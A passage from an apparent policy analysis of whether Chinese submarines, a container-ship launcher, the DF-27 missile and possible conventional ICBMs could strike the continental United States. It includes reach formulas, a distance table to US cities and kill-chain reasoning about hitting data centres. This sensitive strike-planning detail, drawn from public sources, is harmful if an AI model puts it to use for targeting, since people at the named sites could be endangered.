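The submarines' value depends largely on how quiet they are, and there is little public evidence on that. Brookes says the Type 093B has ducted propulsors, which enclose the blades in a shroud to reduce noise, but gives no measurement. In a 2009 chart, the Office of Naval Intelligence ranked the original Type 093 as louder than the Soviet Victor III, a 1970s design, and predicted that the next Chinese class would be quieter than the Victor III but still louder than Soviet boats of the 1980s. That forecast is a weak guide because it is now 17 years old and the 093B is a much-changed boat. Arthur (2026) writes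 in *China's new nuclear submarine breaks cover amid shipbuilding spree* that American submarines are still considered superior. Brookes told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) that China "understands it is behind".

The next class, the Type 095, appeared in satellite images in February 2026. Seif groups it with the Type 093B as a guided-missile submarine, though BGR's *China's Newest Nuclear Submarine Is More Than Just Bigger* notes that outsiders know very little about its missile system. Brookes expects the Type 095 and a new ballistic-missile submarine to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s.

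China is building other new submarines. In July, *Is China building a new type of attack submarine?* (Dominguez, 2026) described a vessel at a Shanghai shipyard that had an unusually small sail, the tower on top of the hull. Analysts thought it might be a new nuclear-powered class with better range. In September, *Chinese Next-Generation Submarine Developments Spotted In New Satellite Imagery* (Newdick and Trevithick, 2026) described another new design under construction at the Bohai yard in north-eastern China. None of the images shows which missiles these submarines will carry.

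China is moving from diesel-electric to all-nuclear submarine construction, and Brookes expects about half of a fleet of up to 80 submarines to be nuclear-powered by 2035. The written testimony projects 20 to 30 new guided-missile and ballistic-missile submarines for the early 2040s. At the hearing, Brookes split the total into 20 modern attack submarines, built to operate well beyond the Second Island Chain, and 10 nuclear-armed boats that would stay in China's near seas. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 10, 2026* (2026) gives a single figure of 20 to 30 "missile-armed" submarines and treats them as part of China's nuclear deterrent, although most would probably have conventional missions.

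### The voyage and what it costs

A submarine would travel nearly 9,000 km from a base on the Yellow Sea, around southern Japan and across the Pacific to a point 1,000 km off Washington State. At 10 knots, the trip would take about 20 days. The submarine could go twice as fast, but it would make more noise and be easier for the US Navy to detect.

The voyage is probably most dangerous near its start. Chinese submarines leave from a few known bases and must pass through gaps in the First Island Chain to reach the open Pacific. Brookes reports that PLA academics worry about the high risk of detection as submarines leave port. The open ocean is vast, but the submarine must then approach a coast that the United States has spent decades learning to monitor. Guillot lists the Navy's undersea surveillance system among the command's established priorities.

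American detection has gaps too. Seif told the hearing that any extra money should go first to searching wide areas of ocean. The US Navy has 48 attack submarines, and in a war over Taiwan it would want most of them in the western Pacific. If the Type 093B is much quieter than its predecessors, one or two could well get through. A campaign would be much harder to plan, since every boat would have to avoid detection on the way out and, if it was to fire more than once, on the way back as well.

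A submarine has to go home to reload because it cannot practically refill its vertical cells in the open ocean. Cranes have to lower each missile into a narrow tube, which requires sheltered water and usually a port. China has no port near North America that it could use for this. A submarine that fired its missiles from waters off the West Coast would have to sail for about 40 days at 10 knots, plus spend time in port, before it could fire again from the same place. The first missile to break the surface would also reveal the submarine's position.

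The number of boats at sea also limits each salvo. Navies can usually sustain about a third of their submarines at sea, because the rest are in maintenance or training. For a fleet of eight Type 093Bs, that means two or three boats with 48 to 72 cells in total. A navy can send out more for a short time if it prepares, but satellite images would show an unusual number of empty berths. For comparison, the United States fired more than 800 Tomahawks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

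Every submarine sent east would also be unavailable for the war China has built its forces to fight. Brookes says Chinese undersea forces must control the near seas, protect the nuclear-armed submarines, cut sea lanes and strike high-value targets. An American aircraft carrier heading for Taiwan is the obvious target for a submarine with 24 anti-ship missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025) calls China's navy formidable in its near seas and describes a growing number of operations farther out.

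The one good military argument for sending a few submarines anyway is that a submarine off California could force the United States to keep ships, aircraft and submarines at home to look for it. In February 1942 a Japanese submarine shelled an oil field near Santa Barbara. It did very little damage, but the next night nervous gunners in Los Angeles fired more than a thousand anti-aircraft shells at planes that weren't there. China might find a similar scare worth the loss of a submarine. But it would be risking one of the best submarines in its fleet, and a strike on the mainland could just as easily strengthen American support for the war.

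### How far inland a missile could reach

If the coast is roughly straight, a missile's maximum reach inland is its range minus the submarine's distance from shore. A missile with a range of 2,000 km launched from 500 km offshore could reach 1,500 km inland, enough to cover the Pacific states and most of the mountain West. With a range of 1,500 km, it could reach only 1,000 km inland, or about as far as Utah.

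The reach shrinks to either side. At a distance y along the coast from the nearest point, and ignoring the curve of the Earth, it falls to

√(R² − y²) − d

The Pacific coast from Canada to Mexico is about 1,900 km long in a straight line, so a submarine opposite its midpoint would be about 950 km along the coast from either end. With the longer-range missile, it could still reach about 1,260 km inland at both ends. One submarine could thus threaten targets in every West Coast state, though with no more than 24 missiles from its cells.

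In practice the reach is shorter. Cruise missiles rarely fly straight to a distant target, because planners route them around radars and high ground, and each detour uses fuel. A cautious captain would also want to fire from farther offshore, where the submarine is safer, but this reduces how far inland the missile can strike. From 1,000 km offshore, the 1,500 km missile reaches only 500 km inland, which leaves out much of the interior West.

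The rest of the country is harder to reach. Iowa is more than 2,000 km from the Pacific, so even a submarine at the coast could not hit it with a missile with a 2,000 km range. Most of Texas is also too far from a launch point 500 km off California. A submarine in the Gulf would be much closer, but to get there it would have to reach the Atlantic and then pass through one of the two straits on either side of Cuba.

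A strike on Virginia or the other eastern states would also require a launch from the Atlantic. The route from China round Africa is more than 25,000 km and takes about eight weeks at 10 knots. A passage under the Arctic ice is shorter but difficult, even for navies that have practised it for decades. Brookes thinks that by 2040 Chinese submarines will probably deploy routinely to the approaches to the Arctic, and "possibly the Atlantic". For years to come, therefore, a Chinese sea-launched strike would mostly threaten the western third of the country.

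A subsonic missile would need over two hours to fly 2,000 km, but that time is of little use to defenders if they don't detect the missile. A Pentagon official told senators in April 2026 that the United States had no defences against advanced cruise missiles (The Washington Times, 2026).

### Warships and a cargo ship with launch containers

China's surface warships have far more launch cells than its submarines. A Type 055, China's largest destroyer, has 112, more than four Type 093Bs combined. Some of those cells have to hold air-defence missiles, but a few destroyers could still carry more land-attack missiles than the whole Type 093B fleet.

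China's surface warships are easy to detect. They have sailed near Alaska's Aleutian Islands several times since 2021, and American coast guard ships and aircraft have met them there. They can legally sail in international waters in peacetime, so in principle they could fire the first shots of a war from there. Once fighting began, they would be thousands of kilometres from friendly air cover and within reach of American aircraft flying from home. They would also need fuel from supply ships, which are slower and even easier to sink. A group of destroyers crossing the Pacific during a crisis over Taiwan would give the United States more than a week's warning.

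A merchant ship would attract less attention. In late December 2025, photographs spread online of a small Chinese container ship at a Shanghai shipyard with missile launchers on its deck. TWZ and other outlets reported on the photographs. The launchers were built into what looked like standard shipping containers and had about 60 tubes in all. The ship also had a large radar, a gun for shooting down incoming missiles, and decoy launchers.

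The rest is inference, because the photographs could not show whether the tubes held missiles or whether the equipment worked. The installation may have been a test, a mock-up or a display for foreign buyers. Russia has marketed a cruise missile hidden in a container since about 2010, so the idea is not new. A prominent radar and gun would spoil any disguise, which suggests that the designers had another purpose, perhaps to add launchers cheaply to the fleet near Taiwan. A small feeder ship is also an odd choice for crossing the Pacific.

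Law is a further obstacle to using such a ship as a disguised raider. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on converting merchant ships, a converted ship counts as a warship only if it carries the outward marks of one and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The customary law of naval war lets a warship sail under false colours but requires it to show its true flag before it attacks. Firing from a ship still posing as an ordinary trader would almost certainly break these rules. A government about to bomb another country's mainland might not care much about breaking them. But China depends on seaborne trade and has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, so it would probably care that the US Navy would have reason to treat every Chinese cargo ship as a possible missile launcher.

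The ship would also have to be in place before a war began, because no Chinese freighter would get near California unchallenged afterward. China would therefore have to keep live missiles close to the American coast during a crisis, on a vessel that the US Coast Guard could board on its way into port. If inspectors found the missiles, the discovery could start a war before China had decided to fight one.

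### The Defense Intelligence Agency's figures

The most quoted numbers for Chinese cruise missiles come from *Golden Dome for America*, a one-page chart that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) published in May 2025. The chart shows the threats that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would have to stop. It estimates that China has 1,000 land-attack cruise missiles now and will have 5,000 by 2035. For Russia, it estimates 300 to 600 now and also 5,000 by 2035.

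The numbers are approximate totals for each country's inventory. The chart does not split them by launcher, and it counts weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The totals include missiles on trucks in China and on bombers, most of which could not get near the continental United States, so China's total of about 1,000 overstates how many could threaten it. The 192 cells on eight Type 093Bs are a better guide to what submarines could bring across the Pacific, though even that figure assumes every boat sails with only land-attack missiles in its cells.

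In the text beside its numbers, the agency wrote that Russia can already strike large parts of the homeland with cruise missiles, while China is "beginning to field similar capabilities" against Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. In 2021 Sugden had treated the Type 093B as a sign that China might one day threaten the same three places. The agency's wording suggests that it had begun to do so by 2025. Ten months later, Guillot was more cautious, writing "in the coming years". The two statements are consistent if the agency meant that the submarines were arriving and Guillot meant that they were not yet ready for the mission.

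The forecast for 2035 deserves some scepticism. *Trump's Golden Dome Missile Defence Idea Faces Numerous Challenges*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the government released the chart instead of a formal National Intelligence Estimate, which all the American intelligence agencies would have prepared together. The chart also appeared a week before the White House announced its plans for the shield, and it does not explain how the agency made its forecasts. China would have to add an average of 400 missiles a year to go from 1,000 to 5,000 in ten years. General Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, told the Senate in April 2026 that China was on track to double its missile systems across several categories, including cruise missiles. Doubling is a much smaller increase than the chart's fivefold one, although the two forecasts may refer to different dates.

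The chart's 2035 figures for China, Russia, North Korea and Iran add up to about 16,500 missiles. Gabbard gave Congress a total of more than 16,000, so the chart is probably her source. Cruise missiles make up 10,000 of the chart's total, and half of those would be Chinese. How many of the Chinese cruise missiles could reach the continental United States would depend mainly on how many submarines China had by then and how many it was willing to send.

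## The DF-27, a conventional missile that reaches part of the continental United States

China could launch the DF-27, a ballistic missile, from its own territory, whereas a submarine has to cross the Pacific before it can fire cruise missiles at California. The DF-27 would cover 8,000 km in about half an hour. It is the only conventional weapon on the Pentagon's list that could reach any of the 48 contiguous states from China. The threat it poses there depends on its actual range and how many China has, and there is little public evidence of either.

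### From "under development" to "fielded"

The Pentagon first mentioned the DF-27 in its 2021 report on China's military. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon Chinese nuke force growing faster than predicted* (2021), the missile was then under development, with "an officially stated range of 5,000-8,000 kilometers".

*China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) quotes the Pentagon's 2022 report, which explained that official Chinese writings give 5,000 to 8,000 km as the span of a "range-class" of long-range missiles. The Pentagon judged that the DF-27 belonged in this class, so the figures are not a Chinese statement about the DF-27 itself. The 2025 table gives the same range. American intelligence may have confirmed it in the meantime, or the Pentagon may have kept the old figures. A missile with a maximum range of 6,000 km would fall in the same class, but it could not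 reach Seattle from anywhere in China.

In its 2024 report, the Pentagon wrote that China "may have deployed" the DF-27. It listed a glide vehicle as a payload option, along with conventional land-attack, conventional anti-ship and nuclear capabilities. The Pentagon had not determined whether the DF-27 was an intermediate-range missile or an ICBM. Chinese media had suggested the missile could reach Alaska and Hawaii. A Chinese commentator had named high-value targets on Guam, and the Pentagon took this as a sign that the PLA would mainly use the DF-27 for conventional strikes within the region.

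The same report said China "may be exploring" conventionally armed missiles of intercontinental range, which would let it threaten the continental United States. So at the end of 2024 the Pentagon apparently did not count the DF-27 as such a weapon. A year later, the Pentagon listed it without qualification as a fielded conventional ICBM.

Erickson calls the 2025 report the first to confirm explicitly that China has deployed the DF-27, which may be slightly too strong. Erickson (2024), in *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report*, had quoted a statement from the 2024 edition that the missile "is deployed", so the wording seems to have differed between versions of that report. The label "ICBM" was more clearly new in 2025. The Pentagon did not explain whether the missile or the intelligence had improved, or whether officials had only changed how they classified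 the missile.

### The flight test in the leaked documents

Public details exist for only one DF-27 flight, and they come from a classified American document leaked on the chat platform Discord in early 2023. The document, dated 28 February, came from the intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers. The Washington Times (2023) quotes it at length. According to the document, China tested a DF-27 on 25 February, and its glide vehicle flew for about 12 minutes and covered about 2,100 km. The analysts thought the missile had a high probability of getting through American missile defences. They also judged that China had probably put small numbers of the missile into service in 2022, in versions for attacking land targets and ships.

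The document is probably genuine. The US government arrested Jack Teixeira, a National Guard airman, for removing classified material, and he pleaded guilty in 2024. A congressman also displayed the DF-27 document at a public hearing while questioning the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific. Wang noted at the time, in *What do the leaked US intelligence files say about China's military?*, that American officials had not authenticated the files individually, and cited CNN and the Washington Post for the same figures on the test.

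If so, American intelligence believed that China had the missile in service almost three years before the Pentagon listed it in its table. The document is useful corroboration because the analysts were writing for the defence secretary and did not expect the public to read it. However, it uses the name CSS-X-24 for the missile, and the X conventionally marks a weapon still in testing. The name may just have been out of date, since militaries often keep testing missiles after the first units receive them.

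The test provides little evidence about the missile's maximum range. The glide vehicle flew about a quarter of 8,000 km, the top of the Pentagon's range estimate, at an average of 2.9 km per second. To fly the full distance, it would need to start at roughly twice that speed. Either the rocket gave it much less than full speed or the vehicle lost speed in turns. Short test flights are normal for China, but it has not publicly demonstrated the 8,000 km range.

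### How a glide vehicle flies

An ordinary ballistic missile on an 8,000 km flight climbs more than 1,200 km above the Earth. Gravity alone sets the path of its warhead for nearly the whole flight, so a brief radar track is enough to predict where it will land.

A glide vehicle starts the same way, on top of a rocket that burns for a few minutes. The rocket then tips onto a flatter path and releases the vehicle near the upper edge of the atmosphere. The vehicle drops until the air is thick enough to hold it up, usually at an altitude of several tens of kilometres, and glides from there. It turns by banking, as an aeroplane does. It has no engine, so drag slows it throughout the glide. It dives as it nears the target.

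How far it glides depends mainly on its starting speed and its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, which measures how much lift the vehicle gets for the drag it suffers. At very high speed the vehicle needs less lift, because it is already partway to the speed at which it would stay in orbit. Balancing the forces gives a glide distance of

x = (L/D) × (R/2) × ln[(gR − v₂²) / (gR − v₁²)]

where v₁ is the speed at the start of the glide, v₂ is the speed at which the vehicle begins its dive, and g and R are again surface gravity and the Earth's radius. The DF-27's lift-to-drag ratio is not public. With an illustrative value of 2.5 and a dive that begins at 2 km per second, a vehicle that starts at 6 km per second glides about 6,300 km. One that starts at 5 km per second glides only about 3,500 km. Losing a sixth of the starting speed thus costs more than 40 per cent of the distance. The rocket's climb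 adds to both figures, and every turn takes something away, because a banked vehicle uses part of its lift to go sideways.

Flying low delays the vehicle's detection by ground radar. Because of the Earth's curve, a ground radar can't see an object 50 km up until it is within about 800 km, but it could see a warhead at 1,200 km altitude from about 3,600 km away. Satellites with infrared sensors would still detect the launch. But the American interceptors in Alaska and California hit warheads in space, and a glide vehicle flies mostly below space. Its low flight path is probably a large part of why the leaked assessment rated the missile so highly against American defences.

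Erickson adds that such vehicles can approach from unexpected directions and exploit gaps in radar coverage. But they may have to slow down towards the end of the flight, because very high speed heats the surrounding air into plasma, an electrically charged gas that can interfere with guidance and communications.

The Pentagon's 2025 table does not show whether the DF-27s in service carry glide vehicles or ordinary warheads, so the 8,000 km figure could apply to either.

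### What a heavier payload costs

A heavier payload also shortens a missile's range. Suppose a missile can send an ordinary warhead 8,000 km on the path that needs the least energy. If a heavier payload raises the mass left when the engines stop by a tenth, the missile's speed at that moment falls by about 0.25 km per second, assuming the exhaust speed of 2.6 km per second used in the earlier rocket calculation. Its range drops to about 7,000 km. From China's north-eastern corner, a missile needs a range of roughly 8,000 km to reach the San Francisco Bay Area but only about 7,000 km to reach Seattle.

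The trade-off between range and payload matters more for a conventional missile than for a nuclear one, because a conventional warhead has to be heavy to do much damage. Designers may have to choose between a light warhead that reaches California and a heavier one that doesn't. The DF-27's published range doesn't specify a payload, so nobody outside the governments concerned can tell whether it applies to a light warhead or a heavy one.

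Range also depends on the missile's path. A flatter path gives the defender less warning, and a steeper one brings the warhead down faster, but both cover less distance than the most energy-efficient path for the same rocket. The Earth's rotation slightly extends the range of eastward flights. A single range figure leaves out all these factors, which is one reason to treat "8,000 km" as approximate.

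### Which states lie within 8,000 km

The launch site matters as much as the payload. The table below gives great-circle distances in kilometres, rounded to the nearest hundred, from four parts of northern China. These launch areas are examples, because the Pentagon's table does not list where the PLA bases the missile.

| Launch area | Anchorage | Honolulu | Seattle | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
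|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern corner | 4,700 | 6,600 | 7,000 | 7,800 | 8,400 |
| Around Harbin | 5,400 | 7,200 | 7,700 | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| Southern Jilin province | 5,800 | 7,300 | 8,000 | 8,800 | 9,400 |
| Around Beijing | 6,400 | 8,200 | 8,700 | 9,500 | 10,100 |

A DF-27 with the full 8,000 km range, launched from China's north-eastern corner, could reach Washington State, Oregon, Idaho, most of Montana, and the northern parts of Nevada and California. The San Francisco Bay Area is only 200 km inside that limit, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the missile's range. Southern California, Texas, the Great Lakes states and the East Coast are out of range from anywhere in China.

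The covered area shrinks quickly as the launcher moves inland. Harbin is less than 700 km from the corner, but a missile launched from there could reach only about as far south as the Oregon-California border. From southern Jilin, near North Korea, it could barely reach Seattle. From Beijing it could not reach any of the 48 contiguous states. Erickson, in *Key Pentagon China Military Power Report Reveal*, says that 8,000 km covers Alaska, Hawaii and "part of" the continental United States. This is correct only for launchers in a fairly small area of north-eastern China.

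A missile flying from that corner towards Seattle would cross the Russian Far East soon after launch. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of some missile tests, according to the Department of Defense. In a war, Beijing would have to choose between warning Moscow in advance of an attack on the United States and letting Russian radar crews detect the missile themselves.

### How much one row can prove

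The 2025 report's only support for a conventional missile that reaches the continental United States is one row of a table and a map of maximum ranges. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance lists the DF-27's accuracy, warhead weight and number of units as unknown. Beijing has published no technical details about the missile, according to 19FortyFive's *China Could, In Theory, Sink A U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier*.

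Official missile counts reveal little about how many DF-27s China has. The Pentagon's 2024 report estimated that China had 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles and 400 ICBMs, but it gave no separate figure for the DF-27, which could have been in either group. The leaked assessment referred to "limited numbers" in 2022, but China has had four years to build more. According to Bloomberg, Chinese missile production appears to have risen in 2025 by the most since 2013. The public record is consistent with an inventory of a few dozen or of well over a hundred, which would pose very different threats.

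There is also no public record of a full-range DF-27 test. China showed with the DF-31B in 2024 that it can conduct such a test and is willing to do so publicly. It may have tested the DF-27 more fully than anyone has reported, and engineers can also learn much from shorter flights on steep trajectories. Still, if the missile has never flown its full range, a commander would take a considerable risk in using it against a target 7,800 km away.

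Corruption adds some doubt about the DF-27's quality. The Department of Defense links corrupt procurement to faults in Chinese equipment, including malfunctioning lids on missile silos. It also says that the removal of Rocket Force leaders may have led China's leaders to question the force's readiness. Neither point shows that the DF-27 itself is faulty.

It seems fairly certain that the DF-27 exists and is in service, because the leaked assessment and the 2025 table agree on this and officials wrote them for different audiences. The Pentagon also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the preface to the 2025 report describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years and calls for more contact between the two militaries. The 8,000 km figure and the size of the force are much less certain, and any threat to the contiguous states depends on both.

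### Erickson's case against the sanctuary

Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College who specialises in China's navy and missiles, draws the strongest conclusion from the table. In *The Pentagon's New China Report*, Erickson (2025) writes that "America's homeland is not a sanctuary from either nuclear or conventional missiles" and considers this one of the Pentagon report's most significant revelations. By this account, China is the first country publicly known to have put a conventional ICBM into service.

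The argument rests partly on China's record of adding range to its conventional missiles for three decades, which makes the DF-27 look like the next step. American precision bombing in the Gulf War of 1991 impressed the PLA, which set up its first conventional missile brigade over the next two years. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but China was not a party to it and built the world's largest force of conventional missiles in that range. By some estimates, China had about seven conventional ballistic missiles for every nuclear one.

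Erickson also cites a 2020 textbook for senior officers from the PLA's National Defense University, which predicted that conventional missiles capable of "rapid global precision attacks" would become an important part of major powers' arsenals. Chinese strategists had therefore thought about such weapons before the DF-27 became public. The prediction is weaker evidence of a plan to attack the American mainland, because it concerns major powers in general and the United States had been studying similar weapons for years.

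Erickson is right that the old immunity is literally gone, at least if the upper part of the range band is accurate. The claim is strongest for Alaska and Hawaii, which Erickson includes in the homeland. From China's north-eastern corner, a missile with a range of 5,000 km could reach Anchorage, and one with a range of 6,600 km could reach Honolulu. It would need nearly 7,000 km to reach the coast of Washington State, and even at 8,000 km most of the 48 contiguous states would be out of range.

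The Pacific Northwest stops being a sanctuary only if missiles that can reach it can also achieve something useful. A few inaccurate missiles with half-tonne warheads might frighten people in Oregon without changing the course of a war. Whether the DF-27 could do more depends on the size of the force and its accuracy at full range, neither of which is public. For now, it is fairer to say that the region is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

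### Effective to 3,700 km, listed at 8,000

The Department of Defense's report seems inconsistent with its table, which lists a range for the DF-27 more than twice the 3,700 km within which the Department expects Chinese strikes to be effective.

The executive summary makes this worse by saying that PLA strikes "could potentially range up to" the same distance, as though no Chinese weapon could fly farther. That cannot be literally true even without the DF-27, because the table also lists the DF-26 at up to 4,000 km and the H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles at up to 5,500 km. The summary looks like a careless paraphrase of the main text's claim about effectiveness, which makes sense.

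The reason is the kill chain. Near China, the surveillance and communication networks that the Department of Defense describes have several layers. Fibre-optic cables connect bases across the mainland, over-the-horizon radars probably cover the waters and skies between the First and Second Island Chains, and patrol aircraft and warships add more detail. Farther away, most of these layers thin out and the PLA has to rely much more on satellites. Guam, in the Second Island Chain, is about 3,000 km from the Chinese coast, so the Pentagon's limit falls roughly where the best radar coverage ends.

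China's satellites are improving quickly. By the end of 2024, China had more than 500 that could collect intelligence, after launching 67 that year. But their information has to pass through command posts and reach a launcher while it is still useful. The PLA may find that difficult even close to home. Erickson highlights the Pentagon's judgement that in a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would probably have trouble coordinating strikes by several services and carrying them out on time.

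Delay matters because a target such as a ship can move before the missile arrives. An aircraft carrier at 30 knots covers about 28 km in half an hour, roughly the DF-27's flight time at maximum range. If the carrier changes course just after the launch, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres when the missile arrives. For a missile flying 1,500 km, which takes about ten minutes, the circle is about 270 square kilometres. Any delay before launch makes the circle larger. At long range, the missile therefore needs either updates on the ship's position during its flight or a sensor that can search a large area of sea in the last moments, while the missile is travelling at several kilometres per second.

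A building has no such circle, so the 3,700 km limit is a poor guide to whether a DF-27 could hit a fixed site in Washington State. The PLA would still need good guidance, working communications with its launchers and a way to assess the damage. Assessing damage to a data centre could be hard, because a satellite picture of a damaged roof would not show whether the computers underneath still worked.

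The estimate and the table can therefore both be right, since the estimate describes roughly where the PLA could fight an effective campaign against forces that move and defend themselves, while the table shows how far a single weapon can fly. For strikes on the American mainland, the more relevant limits are the number of missiles and what each can destroy.

### Carriers, tankers and a limited supply of missiles

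The PLA has many other uses for a missile like the DF-27. It can attack ships, and 19FortyFive argues that it could keep American carriers farther away, which would let China's carriers operate more boldly. The leaked assessment described the missile's purpose as holding targets at risk "beyond the Second Island Chain", which suggests targets in Hawaii and the open Pacific at least as much as on the West Coast.

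Another possible mission for the DF-27 is attacking tankers, flying radar stations and airborne command posts, which normally stay far from the fighting. The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (August 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the PLA has developed glide vehicles that can release air-to-air missiles at these aircraft. The claim comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter. The article mentions both the DF-17 and the DF-27 but does not make clear which would carry the new weapon.

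Shooting down an aircraft this way would be extremely difficult. An airliner-sized tanker flying at 800 km per hour covers 400 km in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in an area about the size of Spain. Tankers often fly in predictable loops, and the air-to-air missiles could search for the target themselves, but the PLA would still need good information about the tanker's position until late in the DF-27's flight. The Straits Times notes that the long kill chain would be easy to disrupt and that the other side might mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

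If the report is right, the PLA seems willing to use very expensive missiles against American support aircraft, because losing a few tankers could ground dozens of fighters over the western Pacific. Every DF-27 fired at Oregon would be unavailable for those targets or for an aircraft carrier. A missile built to hit ships or aircraft may also take time to convert for use against buildings. In a war over Taiwan, a PLA with a small stock of missiles would probably give the mainland United States low priority.

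A conflict that began over AI could be different. If the United States bombed one Chinese site and then stopped, the PLA might have no carriers to hold off and could spare a few DF-27s to respond in kind. According to the Pentagon, PLA writings discuss "warning or demonstration strikes" on selected military, political and economic targets, meant to awe an opponent. Even a small inventory could supply the handful of missiles such a strike would need.

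## Conventional warheads on full-range intercontinental missiles

Even at its longest estimated range, the DF-27 cannot reach most of the 48 contiguous states. China's larger ICBMs, the DF-31 and DF-41, could reach all of them, but they carry nuclear warheads. If China put conventional warheads on missiles of that size, it could threaten any site in the country, including every American AI data centre, from its own territory.

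No public assessment concludes that China has fielded a conventionally armed full-range intercontinental missile. Schneider wrote in *China's Nuclear Delivery Vehicles* (September 2024) that all Chinese strategic missiles were nuclear-armed, except possibly the DF-27. The Pentagon's table of conventional weapons, published 15 months later, added no other exceptions.

Range would be the easy part. From China's north-eastern corner, the southern tip of Florida is about 11,100 km away, just inside the 11,200 km that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives as the shortest range of China's ICBMs. The silo fields lie farther west. The Diplomat's *A Case for China's Pursuit of Conventionally Armed ICBMs*, published in 2021, puts the DF-31's range at roughly 11,000 km, enough to reach much of the continental United States from those fields. The DF-41 and the older DF-5 would cover more. (The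 same article puts the contiguous states beyond the DF-27's reach, which no longer matches the Pentagon's account.)

A heavy conventional payload would reduce this range, but range is a much easier problem than accuracy. By the same calculation as for the DF-27, raising a 12,000 km missile's mass at engine cut-off by a tenth reduces its range to about 10,200 km, which is still enough to reach Washington, D.C., from China's north-eastern corner. The DF-41 can also carry several nuclear warheads, so its designers could replace them with one heavier conventional warhead and perhaps lose no range.

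### The Pentagon's warning of 2023

As early as 2020, the general in charge of defending North America suggested to Congress that China might deploy intercontinental-range hypersonic missiles, as Sugden notes. The formal warning came in October 2023, when the Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023), a summary of that year's China report, stated that China "may be exploring" conventionally armed missiles of intercontinental range. The Pentagon repeated the statement in 2024.

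According to *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs*, published by The War Zone (TWZ), a senior defence official explained the warning to reporters by pointing to the same steady growth in range that Erickson later described, with a conventional ICBM as the next step. The official described only "possible interest", so the warning rested at least partly on extrapolation.

The Pentagon may have been referring to the DF-27. That missile continues the same progression and gives the Rocket Force its first conventional means of hitting the American mainland, as the official said the new weapon would. But the 2023 report also described the DF-27 separately, as a long-range missile in development, which suggests the Pentagon meant a different missile, possibly one with a longer range. The public record does not settle the matter, so the 2023 warning is not firm evidence of a second programme.

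The warning covered more than ordinary ICBMs, since the report used the broader phrase "intercontinental range missile systems". The War Zone mentions two other designs that would fit. One is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a conventional warhead, similar to the nuclear-armed Burevestnik that Russia says it has tested, but there is no sign that China is building one. The other is a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a weapon into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circle of the Earth. China has tested such a system with a hypersonic glide vehicle on a rocket derived from an ICBM, and it could in principle carry a conventional warhead. In the 2021 test, however, the vehicle reportedly missed its target by nearly 40 km, which is too inaccurate even for a nuclear weapon. A conventional warhead would need to be thousands of times more accurate.

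In response to the Pentagon's report as a whole, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the Pentagon of "groundless allegations" and repeated China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Using a conventional ICBM would not break that pledge. Such a missile might appeal to Chinese leaders because it would let them answer non-nuclear strikes on the Chinese mainland without using a nuclear weapon.

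### From a 2004 manual to a 2020 textbook

Chinese military writers raised the idea long before the Pentagon did. In 2004 the PLA produced *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a manual on how its missile force, then called the Second Artillery, would fight. The Diplomat quotes a passage on stopping a "Powerful Enemy", the usual Chinese euphemism for the United States, from intervening in a war. The manual proposes using "long range or intercontinental missiles armed with conventional warheads" for a "long-range warning strike" on the enemy's territory, to make the enemy limit its intervention for fear of further attacks.

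The proposal closely matches the scenario of a conventional Chinese response against the American homeland, but it is a single passage in a manual from 2004. China had no conventional missile at the time that could have carried out such a strike, so the passage described a future option. A DF-27 fired at Alaska or Washington State would count as "long range", and the PLA might not think it needed a bigger missile for a warning.

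The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the National Defense University textbook that predicted a growing role for "conventional strategic missiles", is a more recent but less direct source. According to The Diplomat, the textbook recommends that strategic missile units combine nuclear and conventional capabilities, down to the level of individual formations. It cites American plans for rapid conventional strikes anywhere in the world, and Russia's mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, as evidence of a global trend. It also places most targets for conventional surface-to-surface missiles in the enemy's "strategic depth", far behind the front.

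The textbook gives two reasons for wanting missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads: nuclear strategic missiles are becoming less useful in actual operations, and demand is growing for weapons that can hit hardened, time-sensitive and fleeting targets. The first is a good argument for a conventional ICBM, but the second is weaker because hardened and moving targets would be the hardest to destroy with a conventional warhead fired from 12,000 km away.

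Erickson treats the DF-27 as fulfilling the textbook's prediction within five years. That is plausible, but the match does not show that the textbook led to the missile. The DF-27 was already under development by 2021, so its designers must have started well before students read the 2020 edition. *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, a comparison of the 2017 and 2020 editions by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, describes the textbook's influence on PLA leaders as "almost impossible to gauge". A senior officer may have read the passage as an instruction, a forecast or material for an exam.

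The Diplomat calls its own evidence for a conventional Chinese ICBM "entirely circumstantial". The texts show that for at least two decades some PLA officers have considered the weapon legitimate and useful, but not that anyone has funded it.

### Why warheads drift off target

To fly 12,000 km, a missile must be travelling at about 7.5 km per second when its engines cut off. At that range, a speed error of one metre per second moves the point of impact by about 8.5 km, twice as far as on an 8,000 km flight. An error of one millimetre per second still moves it by more than 8 m. Even the best American nuclear missiles, which fine-tune their speed after the main engines stop, have a CEP of roughly 100 m. That is easily accurate enough for a nuclear warhead but usually far too inaccurate for a conventional one.

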